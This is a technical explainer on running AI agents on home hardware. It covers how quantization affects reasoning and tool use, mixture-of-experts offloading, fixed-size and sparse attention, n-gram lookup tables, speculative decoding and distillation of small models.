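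Low-bit models often fail because they don't stop reasoning. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) used GPTQ to reduce Qwen3-32B to 2 bits. The model's score fell only from 95.8% to 93.3% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, but it fell from 93% to 65% on MATH-500 and from 70% to 16.7% on the 2026 AIME. Qwen3-8B fell from 92.4% to 17.2% on MATH-500 and finished its reasoning on fewer than a quarter of the problems. In some attempts the model looped without finding an answer, and in others it found one but kept checking it until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

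These loops can also cancel the speed gain. In one group of tests, where the 2-bit models were still partly useful, average reasoning length grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200. The 2-bit models generated each token faster but took more than four times as long per problem as the originals. Alimaskina and colleagues wrote a program that detects loops, accepts the model's answer if there is one, and otherwise starts again with the 16-bit model. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 17.2% to 74.2%, but someone who chose 2 bits to save memory is unlikely to have room for the 16-bit model.

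A label such as "2-bit" is a poor guide to how well a model will work. Sukthanker and Cameron's version of Qwen3-8B scored 92.2% on MATH-500 at 2.03 bits per parameter, compared with the 17.2% that Alimaskina and colleagues got with GPTQ. The two groups' tests differed, but that can hardly explain a 75-point gap.

Compression can also reduce accuracy more on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. At 8 bits, they were about as accurate as the originals at any input length. At 4 bits, they lost more accuracy as the input grew, especially when it was not in English. The loss varied widely between models.

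### When small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of finishing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 98% per step, it is 13%. That drop of one percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed in a chat, would cut the number of finished tasks by almost two thirds.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. In practice, errors probably cluster in hard tasks. If half the tasks had no errors and the other half had 98% success per step, the average success per step would still be 99%, but 57% of tasks would succeed instead of 37%. Errors can also make further errors more likely, for example when an agent builds on its own faulty edit, which lowers the success rate.

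Recovering from errors makes a bigger difference. If each agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the success rate over 100 steps rises to 90% for the agent that gets 99% of steps right and to 82% for the one that gets 98% right. The weaker agent is then only 8 points behind, although it spends more time on repairs.

Compression can make an agent's tool calls fail more often while barely changing how many tasks it completes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents that called tools to help simulated customers and were allowed up to ten failed calls per task. On the telecom tasks, the original Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7% and the 4-bit version 65.4%, a difference well within chance. But the share of calls to tools the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, and the average number of failed calls per task rose from 1.45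 to 3.64.

Both versions completed 55% of the tasks in which a call had failed, but the 4-bit version had more failed calls. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a task failed after more than two bad calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. The same would apply to real agents whose mistakes are hard to undo, such as those that send emails or delete files. A call to a missing tool produces an error message, but a wrong edit may pass every test, and even ten chances wouldn't help much with a mistake that goes unnoticed.

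The 4-bit Gemma made almost no new kinds of mistake. Nearly all the unavailable tools it tried to call were ones the original had also tried to call, and most were for actions only the customer could take, such as switching a phone to airplane mode. Jang and colleagues' explanation is that rounding slightly shifts the scores the model gives its options, which changes its choice only when two options were already close. This could be one reason agents are more sensitive to rounding than chatbots, since one different word in a tool call can select the wrong tool, while in a chat either of two closely scored words usually leads to an equally good sentence.

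Most of the models did better than Gemma-4-31B. Errors clearly increased in only two of the ten combinations of model and task type. Qwen3.6-27B, which already rarely called missing tools, went from 96.3% to 96.9% at 4 bits. At 8 bits, no model made significantly more errors. Jang and colleagues also changed the harness to remind the agent of its actual tools after each failed call. With these reminders, the 4-bit Gemma completed 71.3% of tasks, more than the original model completed without them.

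Unlike the study of long inputs, this study found no sign that 4-bit models get worse as a task goes on. The 4-bit Gemma made 1.3 to 2 times as many of these errors as the original throughout, with no steady rise. But the median task took only about 16 turns, which is short compared with many coding sessions.

Dong and colleagues found larger losses in an older set of tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller. At 4 bits, the models lost only 1 to 3% on tool use and multi-step planning, but 10 to 15% on tasks closer to real applications, such as games and simulated science experiments.

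### Coding agents

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) quantized four coding models to 4 bits, once with GPTQ and once with AWQ. Each model worked on 115 competition problems and could run its code up to five times per problem before submitting it. None of the eight compressed versions was significantly worse than its original. The evidence is limited, however, because the problems were so hard that even the best original, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, solved only 13.9%. Its score fell to 10.7% with AWQ and 11.0% with GPTQ, a loss of more than a fifth of its successes if the drop is real. All six compressed Qwen versions scored lower than their originals, while Devstral, the fourth model, scored slightly higher when compressed.

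Compression changed how the models worked more than it changed their scores. Over three runs, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 with the help of test runs. After compression with AWQ, it solved 25, all with test runs. The compressed model may have needed the feedback to correct errors that the original didn't make. Devstral, by contrast, almost stopped using its tool after compression.

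Jha's experiments also suggest that feedback helps compressed models. Each model attempted 542 short Python problems, then could revise each failed solution once after seeing the failing test's input and expected output. The 2-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (13 GB) scored lower than the 8-bit version (38 GB) on the first attempt, but after revision it scored 86.0% and the 8-bit version 85.8%. This doesn't show that a 2-bit model makes a good coding agent, because repairing one function when given the expected output is much easier than finding a bug in a large project.

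It is also unclear how well Qwen3.8-27B's benchmark scores apply to the compressed copies people run at home. Unsloth says an 8-bit version performs almost identically to the original, but that version is too big for a 24 GB card. Meswani presents Microsoft's 4-bit version alongside the scores Qwen published for its own release. The 4-bit version may well come close to those scores, given how little compression reduced Qwen3.6-27B's performance in the customer-service test. But that test was much shorter than some of Qwen's coding benchmarks, which allow hours of work.

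### A larger model or more bits?

Someone with a fixed amount of memory can run a large model at a few bits per weight or a smaller one at more. Down to about 4 bits, the larger model is usually the better choice because the compression reduces its capability only slightly. Halving the number of parameters to keep 8 bits would normally reduce capability more.

Whether a 2-bit model beats a smaller 8-bit model depends on the compression method. In the table above, Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits beats every 2-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 and uses less memory than some of them. However, Sukthanker and Cameron's 2-bit version of the 1.7B model keeps more knowledge, scoring 47.0% on the multiple-choice test MMLU compared with 40.1% for the 0.6B model. *R2Q* (2025) compressed Qwen3-8B to 2 bits with another method and got 46.4% on MMLU. The original Qwen3-1.7B scored 55.6%, and at 8 bits it would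 take about as much memory as the compressed 8B model. With Sukthanker and Cameron's method, however, the 2-bit 8B model scores 64.8%.

For harder reasoning, a smaller model at 4 bits or more looks safer than a larger model compressed further. A "2-bit" GGUF of Qwen3-14B needs 5.75 GB and solves 63.0% of the AIME problems. The original Qwen3-8B solves 71.2%, and a 4-bit copy would need about 5 GB. If 4-bit compression reduces its accuracy as little as it reduced Qwen3-1.7B's on MATH-500, the 8B model would score higher than the 14B model and use less memory.

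A larger model trained for low precision can outperform a smaller 16-bit model that takes up the same memory. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compared three models whose weights each took about 7.8 GB: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit one on every test. The 1-bit model did best on most of them, including the coding tests, although the 4-bit model did best on GSM8K. None of these was an agent test. For now, a smaller model is a better choice for an agent than one compressed far below 4 bits, unless the compressed model comes with good results on similar tasks.

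Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit in a home computer even with rounding and pruning combined. At 1.58 bits per parameter it would need about 555 GB, and pruning half of its parameters would still leave nearly 280 GB.

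## Which model designs suit a machine with little fast memory?

Compression shrinks a model after training, but a developer can also design a model from the start for a computer with little fast memory and plenty of slow memory. Ordinary desktop memory is larger and cheaper than the memory on an RTX 5090 but about twenty times slower, and solid-state drives are slower still. A design suits such a machine if each token requires little data, or if the engine can fetch the data from slow memory before the processor needs it.

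### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects which weights to use for each token. The diagram *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture* shows how one such model does this. In each of 40 layers, the router multiplies the token's current representation (2,048 numbers) by a small matrix, which gives a score for each of 256 experts. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The router keeps the eight largest and rescales them to add up to 1. The layer then adds up the eight experts' outputs in those proportions, along with the output of a "shared" expert that every token passes through.

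Suppose there are only four experts, with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the router keeps two. Softmax gives them weights of 61%, 22%, 14% and 3%. After rescaling, the first expert contributes 73% and the second 27%, and the processor doesn't read the other two.

Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in early December 2026, also has 40 layers, 256 experts and eight selections per token. The dimensions in PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026) imply about 3.1 million parameters per expert and 32 billion for all the experts together, nearly the whole model. The nine experts that a token passes through in each layer total only 1.1 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and the other parts that every token uses bring the active parameters to about 3 billion. The remaining experts must still be stored where the machine can access them, because the next token may use them.

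A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can run much faster than a dense one. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* measured 173 tokens per second for a 4-bit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020 with a bandwidth of 936 GB/s. The dense Qwen3.8-27B cannot exceed 53 tokens per second on that card, although its file is smaller. But speed depends only loosely on the number of active parameters. Bandwidth alone would allow the 35B model to reach almost 500 tokens per second, and it probably falls short because the card spends much of its time starting many small calculations.

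### Keeping the experts elsewhere

Since each token uses only a few experts, an engine can keep the experts in ordinary memory and the parts that every token needs on the graphics card. This is called offloading, and both llama.cpp and KTransformers, an engine from Tsinghua University, support it. During decoding, the main processor usually does the experts' arithmetic, so only the token's representation, a few kilobytes, has to move between the card and ordinary memory, instead of hundreds of megabytes of weights.

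InsiderLLM measured how much keeping experts in ordinary memory slows Qwen4-35B-A3B. With every layer on an RTX 3090, the model used 22.3 GiB of the card's memory and generated 127 tokens per second. With all the experts in ordinary memory, it used 3.5 GiB of the card's memory and generated 42 tokens per second. On a 12 GB RTX 3060, with the experts of 16 layers on the card and those of the other 24 in ordinary memory, it generated 34 tokens per second. These speeds are usable for cards that can't hold the whole model.

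Prefill slows down more. A single token needs eight experts per layer, but 512 input tokens make 4,096 selections among 256 experts, so the engine needs almost all of them. It also has to do much more arithmetic than the main processor can do quickly. On the RTX 3090, prefill fell from 4,614 tokens per second to 610 when the experts moved to ordinary memory. At those rates, an agent would take 98 seconds to read 60,000 tokens instead of 13. Even with prefix caching, it would have to wait again whenever the harness rewrites the early part of the history.

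Experts can also stay on disk, but this works much better for small models than for large ones. Reading Kimi K3.1 Pro's 52 GB per token would take seconds, while Qwen4-35B-A3B's selected experts take up less than 0.6 GB at 4 bits. A drive that reads 10 GB/s could supply them in under 60 milliseconds, enough for about 17 tokens per second with no experts kept in memory.

The engine can't determine which experts a layer needs until the previous layer has finished, so the processor has to wait for the disk. PyTorchKR's *edge0* (2026) describes how the company Edge0 reduces this delay in a system based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A small extra component predicts the router's choices, and the engine starts loading those experts while the processor is still working on earlier layers. If a prediction is wrong, the engine has to fetch the right expert, which takes extra time. Edge0 (2026) reports more than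 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, using about 2.5 GB of memory.

### How Edge0-145B reaches 29 GB

In November 2026 Edge0 released a much larger model, Edge0-145B, with 145 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active. The company reports a peak memory use of 29 GB and more than 80 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro. At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would take up 72.5 GB.

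Part of the saving comes from the design of the experts. In an ordinary mixture of experts, every expert has its own complete set of matrices. In Edge0-145B, each group of 64 experts shares two large matrices, and each expert adds only a small set of its own parameters. The engine therefore stores and reads the large matrices once per group. This sharing probably limits how much the experts can specialise.

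The rest comes from spreading the model over three kinds of memory. The engine keeps frequently used experts in graphics memory, about 40 GB of experts in system memory, and about 48 GB of "vocabulary data" on the drive. According to KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026), the model is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a lookup table of 51 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the table would take up 47.5 GiB, so it is probably the vocabulary data.

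The 29 GB figure is hard to reconcile with this description, because graphics and system share the same memory on a MacBook Pro, and a 40 GB library alone exceeds 29 GB. The two figures may come from different machines, or the 29 GB may exclude parts of the library that the operating system keeps in spare memory and can discard, which many measuring tools don't count. In the second case, a 32 GB laptop might run the model, but more slowly, because it would have to reread discarded experts from the drive. KIberblick notes that Edge0 doesn't specify the laptop it tested and mentions one with 48 GB as an example. A buyer would be safer planning for at least that much.

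Generating 80 tokens a second also implies an expensive laptop. Ten billion active parameters at 4 bits occupy 5 GB, which the chip must read for each token, so this speed requires 400 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The basic M5 chip has 153 GB/s. Edge0 also drafts several tokens at once, which lowers the requirement, but probably not by enough for the basic chip. Edge0-145B's scores, such as 64.6 on the coding-agent test DeepSWE 1.1, come mostly from the company's own tests, and as of mid-November it had not yet published the technical report that would let others repeat them.

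### A memory of fixed size

A mixture of experts does not stop the KV cache from growing. Three quarters of Qwen3.8-27B's layers avoid this growth by using a design called Gated DeltaNet. Each head in these layers keeps a single table of numbers, its state, which it updates after every token instead of storing that token's key and value.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the update rule. In words:

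faded state = α × old state

error = new value − the value that the faded state returns for the new key

new state = faded state + β × new key × error

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. A low α makes the head forget everything faster, and a high β makes it store the new value more completely. To retrieve a stored value, the head multiplies the state by a query, much as it would compare a query with keys in ordinary attention.

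Suppose keys have two numbers, values have one, and α and β are both 1. A log file gives a timeout of 5 seconds, which the head stores under the key (1, 0). The state becomes (5, 0). Later in the log, the timeout changes to 7. The state returns 5 for this key, so the error is 2, and the new state is (7, 0). A simpler design that only added new entries would return 12.

Next, the head stores the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The state returns 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 for this key, so the error is −2.2 and the new state is (5.68, −1.76). The new key correctly returns 2, but the old key now returns 5.68 instead of 7 because the two keys overlap. With two numbers per key, at most two keys can avoid overlapping. Real keys have 128 numbers, so each head can hold at most 128 keys without overlap, while an agent's history may contain 60,000 tokens.

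In exchange, the state stays small. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B*, an earlier model with the same arrangement of layers has 48 heads in each of 48 layers, and each head has a state of 128 × 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the states take up about 75 MB in total, as much as the model's ordinary cache needs for 1,150 tokens.

### Why one layer in four still remembers everything

Overlap is a serious problem for an agent that has to copy a file path or an error code exactly. The remaining quarter of Qwen3.8-27B's layers therefore use full attention, which can look up any earlier token. The Qwen team says this kind of retrieval is difficult to reproduce with any fixed-size memory, and finds the full-attention layers particularly important for long texts.

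Mixing full attention with other layer types doesn't seem to make models worse in general. The team trained three models with 25 billion parameters each, on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two replaced it in three quarters of the layers, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with a "sliding window", in which each token can draw on only the last 128 tokens. Averaged over nine tests, the full-attention model scored 49.9%, the sliding-window model 51.2% and the Gated DeltaNet model 53.8%. The Gated DeltaNet model scored lower than the full-attention model only on EvalPlus, a coding test, by 1.3 points. But all nine tests use fairly short texts, so they are weak evidence about recall late in a long session.

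Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps the same three-to-one proportion but replaces full attention with sparse attention, in which each token looks at only part of the history. The model averages the keys of each group of four neighbouring tokens, and a small component called an indexer scores these averages. Attention then uses only the 512 groups with the highest scores, or 2,048 tokens, plus up to three tokens at the end that don't yet fill a group. In a text of a million tokens, that is 0.2% of the total.

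At that length, the Qwen team measured sparse attention as 7.6 times faster than full attention in prefill and 4.9 times faster in decoding, counting only the attention calculation. The gain is much smaller at the lengths that fit on most home machines. In InsiderLLM's tests, Qwen4 decoded 5% slower with a history of 8,192 tokens than with none, while Qwen3.6, which uses full attention in a quarter of its layers, decoded 4% slower.

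Sparse attention also saves only limited memory. The engine has to keep the keys and values of the whole history in those ten layers, since a later token may need any of them. Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, but PyTorchKR reports that one SGLang setup on an RTX 5090 has room for only 32,768.

Averaging can hide a token that matters. Suppose one token in a group matches the query with a score of 8 and the other three score −2 each. The group averages 0.5 and ranks below a group of four tokens that score 1 each. The Qwen team counters this by training the indexer to rate each group by its most important token. Each of the ten layers also makes its own selection for every new token, so one layer may find a token that another misses. The model should usually still find a single file path, but tasks that depend on thousands of scattered details at once, such as checking every use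 of a function in a large project, seem more at risk.

### Looking things up instead of computing them

Language models spend some of their computation on recognising familiar phrases. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), most of them at DeepSeek, point out that a model may need several layers to work out which person or place a few tokens refer to. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, they propose Engram, a large table in which the model can look up what it has learned about short sequences of tokens (n-grams).

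Qwen4-35B-A3B has such a table, with about 20 billion parameters on top of the 35 billion in its name. Suppose the model is reading "leap year rule" and each word is one token. At "rule", the engine looks up the last two tokens, "year rule", and the last three, "leap year rule". Kellogg (2026) explains in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* that the engine finds eight rows for each sequence. Each row contains 128 numbers, so the sixteen rows together make a list of 2,048 numbers, the same length as the token's representation.

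A table with a separate row for every sequence would be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens allows 62 billion pairs and far more triples. Qwen4's table has about 160 million rows. The engine therefore calculates the row number with a hash, a fixed formula that assigns many sequences to the same row. *Lookup-Table Recurrent Language Models for Long Tail Speech Recognition* (2021) used a simple one:

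row = (first token + second token × vocabulary size) mod number of rows

"Mod" means the remainder after division. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and a table of 7 rows, the pair (3, 8) gives 83 mod 7 = 6. The pair (3, 1) gives 13 mod 7, which is also 6, so two unrelated pairs share a row. Qwen4 uses eight different hashes per sequence, so two sequences that collide in one rarely collide in all eight.

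A sequence retrieves the same row wherever it occurs, although the sequence's meaning may differ. In Engram, a "gate" compares the retrieved numbers with the token's current representation and reduces the numbers' influence when the two don't match. Qwen4 has similar gates.

The table can sit in slow memory because the row numbers depend only on the input tokens. They are available before any computation starts, whereas the engine can identify the experts it needs only one layer at a time. Qwen4 uses the table at its second layer, so the engine can fetch the rows while the card computes the first. This takes little bandwidth, because the sixteen rows for each token total 4 KiB at 16 bits per value, or about 400 KiB per second at 100 tokens per second. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and lost less than 3% of the model's speed.

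InsiderLLM's tests on the RTX 3090 support this. Moving the table from ordinary memory to the drive slowed decoding only from 126.6 to 123.5 tokens per second. It slowed prefill by 22%, probably because processing thousands of input tokens per second requires tens of thousands of small, scattered reads. InsiderLLM also put the table in graphics memory, using a heavily compressed version of the model to make room, and decoding fell to 2.25 tokens per second. Graphics memory is by far the fastest of the three, so the slowdown must come from how the software handled the table.

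### What a lookup table adds

N-gram tables are older than large language models. The 2021 speech-recognition model had one, and *NGM* (2026) lists several later designs, including SCONE and LongCat-Flash-Lite. Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models, each with 27 billion parameters and the same amount of computation per token. One had an n-gram table, and the other had more experts instead. The model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU, and also 5.0 higher on the reasoning test BBH and 3.0 higher on the coding test HumanEval. In a test that hides several facts in a long text, its accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 84.2% for the other model. Their explanation is that lookups handle local phrases, which leaves attention free for distant parts of the text.

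A table can't replace the experts, though. In smaller models with a fixed total size, the best results came from giving the table 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Models with much larger tables did worse because they had too few experts left. Total size matters less to a home user, because drive space costs far less than graphics memory, so a developer can add a table without taking parameters from the experts. The Qwen team found that larger tables kept improving the model's predictions of text, but its test scores levelled off.

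Cheng and colleagues also switched off a trained model's table to see what it contributed. Kellogg calculates that the model lost 56 to 71% of its score on factual recall, 24 to 42% on code and 7 to 19% on reading comprehension. These losses probably overstate how much a model needs a table, because a model trained without one would have learned to compensate. The smaller loss on reading comprehension suggests that an agent could still understand a file it was given even if the table were poor.

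Kellogg describes another way to save memory, called looping, in which a model runs the same layers several times. Inkling 2 Mini stores 24 layers and runs the middle twelve three times, so the processor goes through 48 steps for every token. The model therefore takes up less memory than one with 48 separate layers, but isn't any faster.

### Drafting several tokens at once

In speculative decoding, the main model checks several drafted tokens in a single pass. When it rejects one, the engine discards everything after it.

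The right checking rule gives the user exactly the same distribution of outputs as the main model alone. If the main model gives a drafted token probability p and the drafter gives it q, the engine accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens whose p is larger than q, in proportion to p − q.

Suppose the main model would write "year" with a probability of 60% and "day" with 40%, while the drafter proposes "year" 90% of the time and "day" 10%. The engine accepts a proposed "year" with probability 60 ÷ 90, or two thirds, so an accepted "year" occurs 60% of the time. It always accepts "day", which adds 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects "year" and writes "day", the only word the drafter proposes too rarely. The totals are 60% and 40%, the same as the main model's. This works for any number of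 tokens, because accepted drafts supply the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token and replacements supply the rest of the main model's probability. A bad drafter therefore slows generation without lowering the quality of the output.

How much time the method saves depends on how often the main model accepts the drafts:

expected tokens per pass = (1 − aⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

Here n is the number of drafted tokens and a is the chance that the main model accepts each one, assumed to be the same for every token. With four drafted tokens, each pass yields 3.4 tokens at an acceptance rate of 80% and 1.9 at 50%. The time the drafter takes reduces the gain.

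Many recent models come with their own drafter. In multi-token prediction, or MTP, the developer trains extra layers to predict tokens beyond the next one. Qwen4-35B-A3B's MTP module has 2 billion parameters. On an Apple M5 chip, with the model at 4 bits, the module made generation 22% faster, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). On the RTX 3090, InsiderLLM found that it reduced generation to 82 to 98% of the normal speed.

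Part of the reason may be that speculative decoding and mixtures of experts each reduce the other's benefit. A dense model reads the same weights whether it checks one token or five, but a mixture of experts selects eight experts separately for each token. If those selections are independent, checking five tokens takes about 38 different experts per layer, which roughly doubles the total amount of data the model reads. At an acceptance rate of 50%, that alone cancels the gain from speculative decoding. Neighbouring tokens tend to share some experts, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

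The dense Qwen3.8-27B should benefit more. Microsoft's Foundry Local pairs it with a drafter called DFlash2, as Meswani describes. *DFlash* (2026) introduced DFlash2's predecessor, which drafts a whole block of tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. *MMFlash* (2026) explains that this leaves time for a larger and more accurate drafter. Training penalizes mistakes early in the block more heavily, because a wrong first token makes the rest useless.

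According to *DeLS-Spec* (2026), the weakness of this approach is that the drafter chooses each token in the block without knowing the others. If the text could continue with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the drafter might propose "New Angeles", and the main model would reject the second word. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used inference engine for servers, tested five drafting methods on data-centre chips and found that the effect depended on the model, the drafter, the task and the number of drafted tokens, so home users have to try it on their own machines.

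### A dense 27B model or a 35B model with 3B active?

Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B are plausible choices for a home agent. The speeds below are for 4-bit versions without drafting, and those marked "at most" are upper limits calculated from memory bandwidth.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 27 billion | about 3 billion |
| File size | 17.77 GB | 23.66 GB, plus 11.52 GB for the lookup table |
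| Decoding on an RTX 3090 | at most 53 tokens/s | 127 tokens/s (measured) |
| Decoding on a Strix Halo desktop | at most 14 tokens/s | at most about 100 tokens/s |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 61.8 |

The mixture-of-experts model is much faster than the dense model and scores much higher on DeepSWE. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* gives it a Terminal-Bench score of 21.2, but on version 4.1 of the test, which isn't comparable with the dense model's 73.0 on version 2.1.

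Qwen4-35B-A3B is also about four months newer, so its lead on DeepSWE doesn't show that its design is better. Alibaba released both designs in the Qwen3.5 generation, and they scored almost the same on tests of knowledge. The dense Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.1 on MMLU-Pro and 93.2 on MMLU-Redux, while the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 85.3 and 93.3. The mixture of experts needed 30% more parameters to match the dense model, but only about a ninth of the computation per token. The designs may differ more on long agent tasks.

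Other results for Qwen4-35B-A3B are less impressive than its DeepSWE score. PyTorchKR compares it with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. The smaller model scores higher on six of Alibaba's own twelve tests and lower on the other six, but it is far behind on one of them, the coding test FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 16.1 to the larger model's 27.1. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gives the smaller model 24.7 on its overall index and the larger one 28.5. A lookup table and a newer design evidently don't fully make up for having fewer experts.

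The choice depends mostly on the machine. Both models fit on a 24 GB card, but Qwen4-35B-A3B leaves less room for context. InsiderLLM's copy took up 22.5 GiB with space for 32,768 tokens, while Microsoft's version of the dense model allows 64K. Unsloth recommends a somewhat smaller 4-bit file for such cards. The dense model may suit someone who needs long histories and can accept slower output.

With less graphics memory, the mixture of experts is clearly better. A 12 GB card would have to leave about 7 GB of the dense model in ordinary memory and read all of it for every token, which limits it to about 9 tokens per second. The same kind of card ran Qwen4-35B-A3B, the mixture of experts, at 34 tokens per second. The computer in that test had 32 GB of ordinary memory, too little for both the offloaded experts and the lookup table, and InsiderLLM got better results by leaving the table on the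 drive.

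## How are small models trained to do what large ones did?

In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model that fits on a gaming graphics card when quantized to 4 bits. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* compares it with the company's largest open-weight model of the previous generation, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
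|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
| SkillsBench | 48.2 | 30.0 |

Compressing the older model could not have achieved this. Fitting 397 billion parameters into a 17.77 GB file would leave 0.36 bits for each, and most methods already damage a model badly at 2 bits. Compression is also only meant to preserve what a model can do, and the new model does more than the old one.

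Alibaba ran these tests itself, using its own harness for the two SWE-bench tests. The new model's lead on SWE-bench Verified is five tasks out of 500, which could be chance, but its leads on Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench are much larger. The new model takes up less memory than the old one, but because it is dense, it does about 60% more arithmetic per token.

Alibaba didn't explain in the announcement how it trained the model. Developers of small models generally train them on far more text than usual, have them learn from stronger models, and let them practise on tasks that a program can check.

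### More text per parameter

The computation needed to train a model depends on its size and on the amount of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In 2022 DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. It found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, now known as the Chinchilla ratio after the model trained to test it. But this ratio doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards. A home user doesn't pay for the training and has limited memory, so a smaller model trained for longer suits them better.

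Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B, for example, on 18 trillion tokens, or 554 per parameter. With the same computation, it could have trained a model of about 170 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. That model would probably have predicted text somewhat better, but it would have needed five times the memory.

In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. These examples come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*:

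| Model | Released | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |

Part of the trend therefore comes from the switch to mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were trained on a lot of text per active parameter, but only slightly more than Chinchilla, or less, per stored parameter. Small dense models are in fact trained on more text for their size.

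Extra text can't make up for size indefinitely. Researchers often describe a model's prediction error with a formula like this one, from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*:

error = a ÷ parametersᵅ + b ÷ tokensᵝ

More text shrinks only the second term. However long the training lasts, the first term stays as large as the model's size makes it.

### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can learn to match its probabilities for every possible next token:

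loss = sum over all tokens of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 70% to "year", 20% to "date" and 10% to "month" as the next word, while the student assigns 40%, 40% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.39 − 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.18. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities that "date" was more likely than "month", while ordinary training text would show only that the next word was "year".

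A simpler method is to have the teacher write out solutions and train the student on the text. It works even with closed models that don't reveal their probabilities, though companies dispute whether outsiders may use these models this way. DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025, when it trained several small models on about 800,000 samples, most written by its 671-billion-parameter R1. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the versions based on Qwen2.5 scored 55.5% with 7 billion parameters and 69.7% with 14 billion on the 2024 AIME maths competition. A later 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from an updated R1, reached 86%.

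With this method, each further gain takes more training data than the last. Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 worked problems and got 60% on the same test. Extrapolating from the trend, it estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million problems.

The student also learns only from situations the teacher encountered. A strong teacher rarely makes a bad edit, so its solutions contain few examples of how to recover from one. When the student makes a bad edit, it is in a situation it has little training for, and its next steps are likely to be worse.

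A teacher's solutions can also depend on knowledge that the student lacks. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on Qwen3-32B's search sessions to answer questions that require combining several facts. The student's score rose only from 50.6 to 53.2. The teacher had often relied on its own stored knowledge, and a student without that knowledge is guessing when it copies those steps.

### Grading the student's own attempts

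On-policy distillation avoids the problem of unfamiliar situations. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point:

penalty for a token = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 80% and the teacher gave 5%, the penalty is log(16), or about 2.8. If both gave it 90%, the penalty is zero. Averaged over many attempts, these penalties equal the KL divergence with the two models' roles reversed. This version penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives. That suits a small model, which can learn one good way of doing a task instead of all of them.

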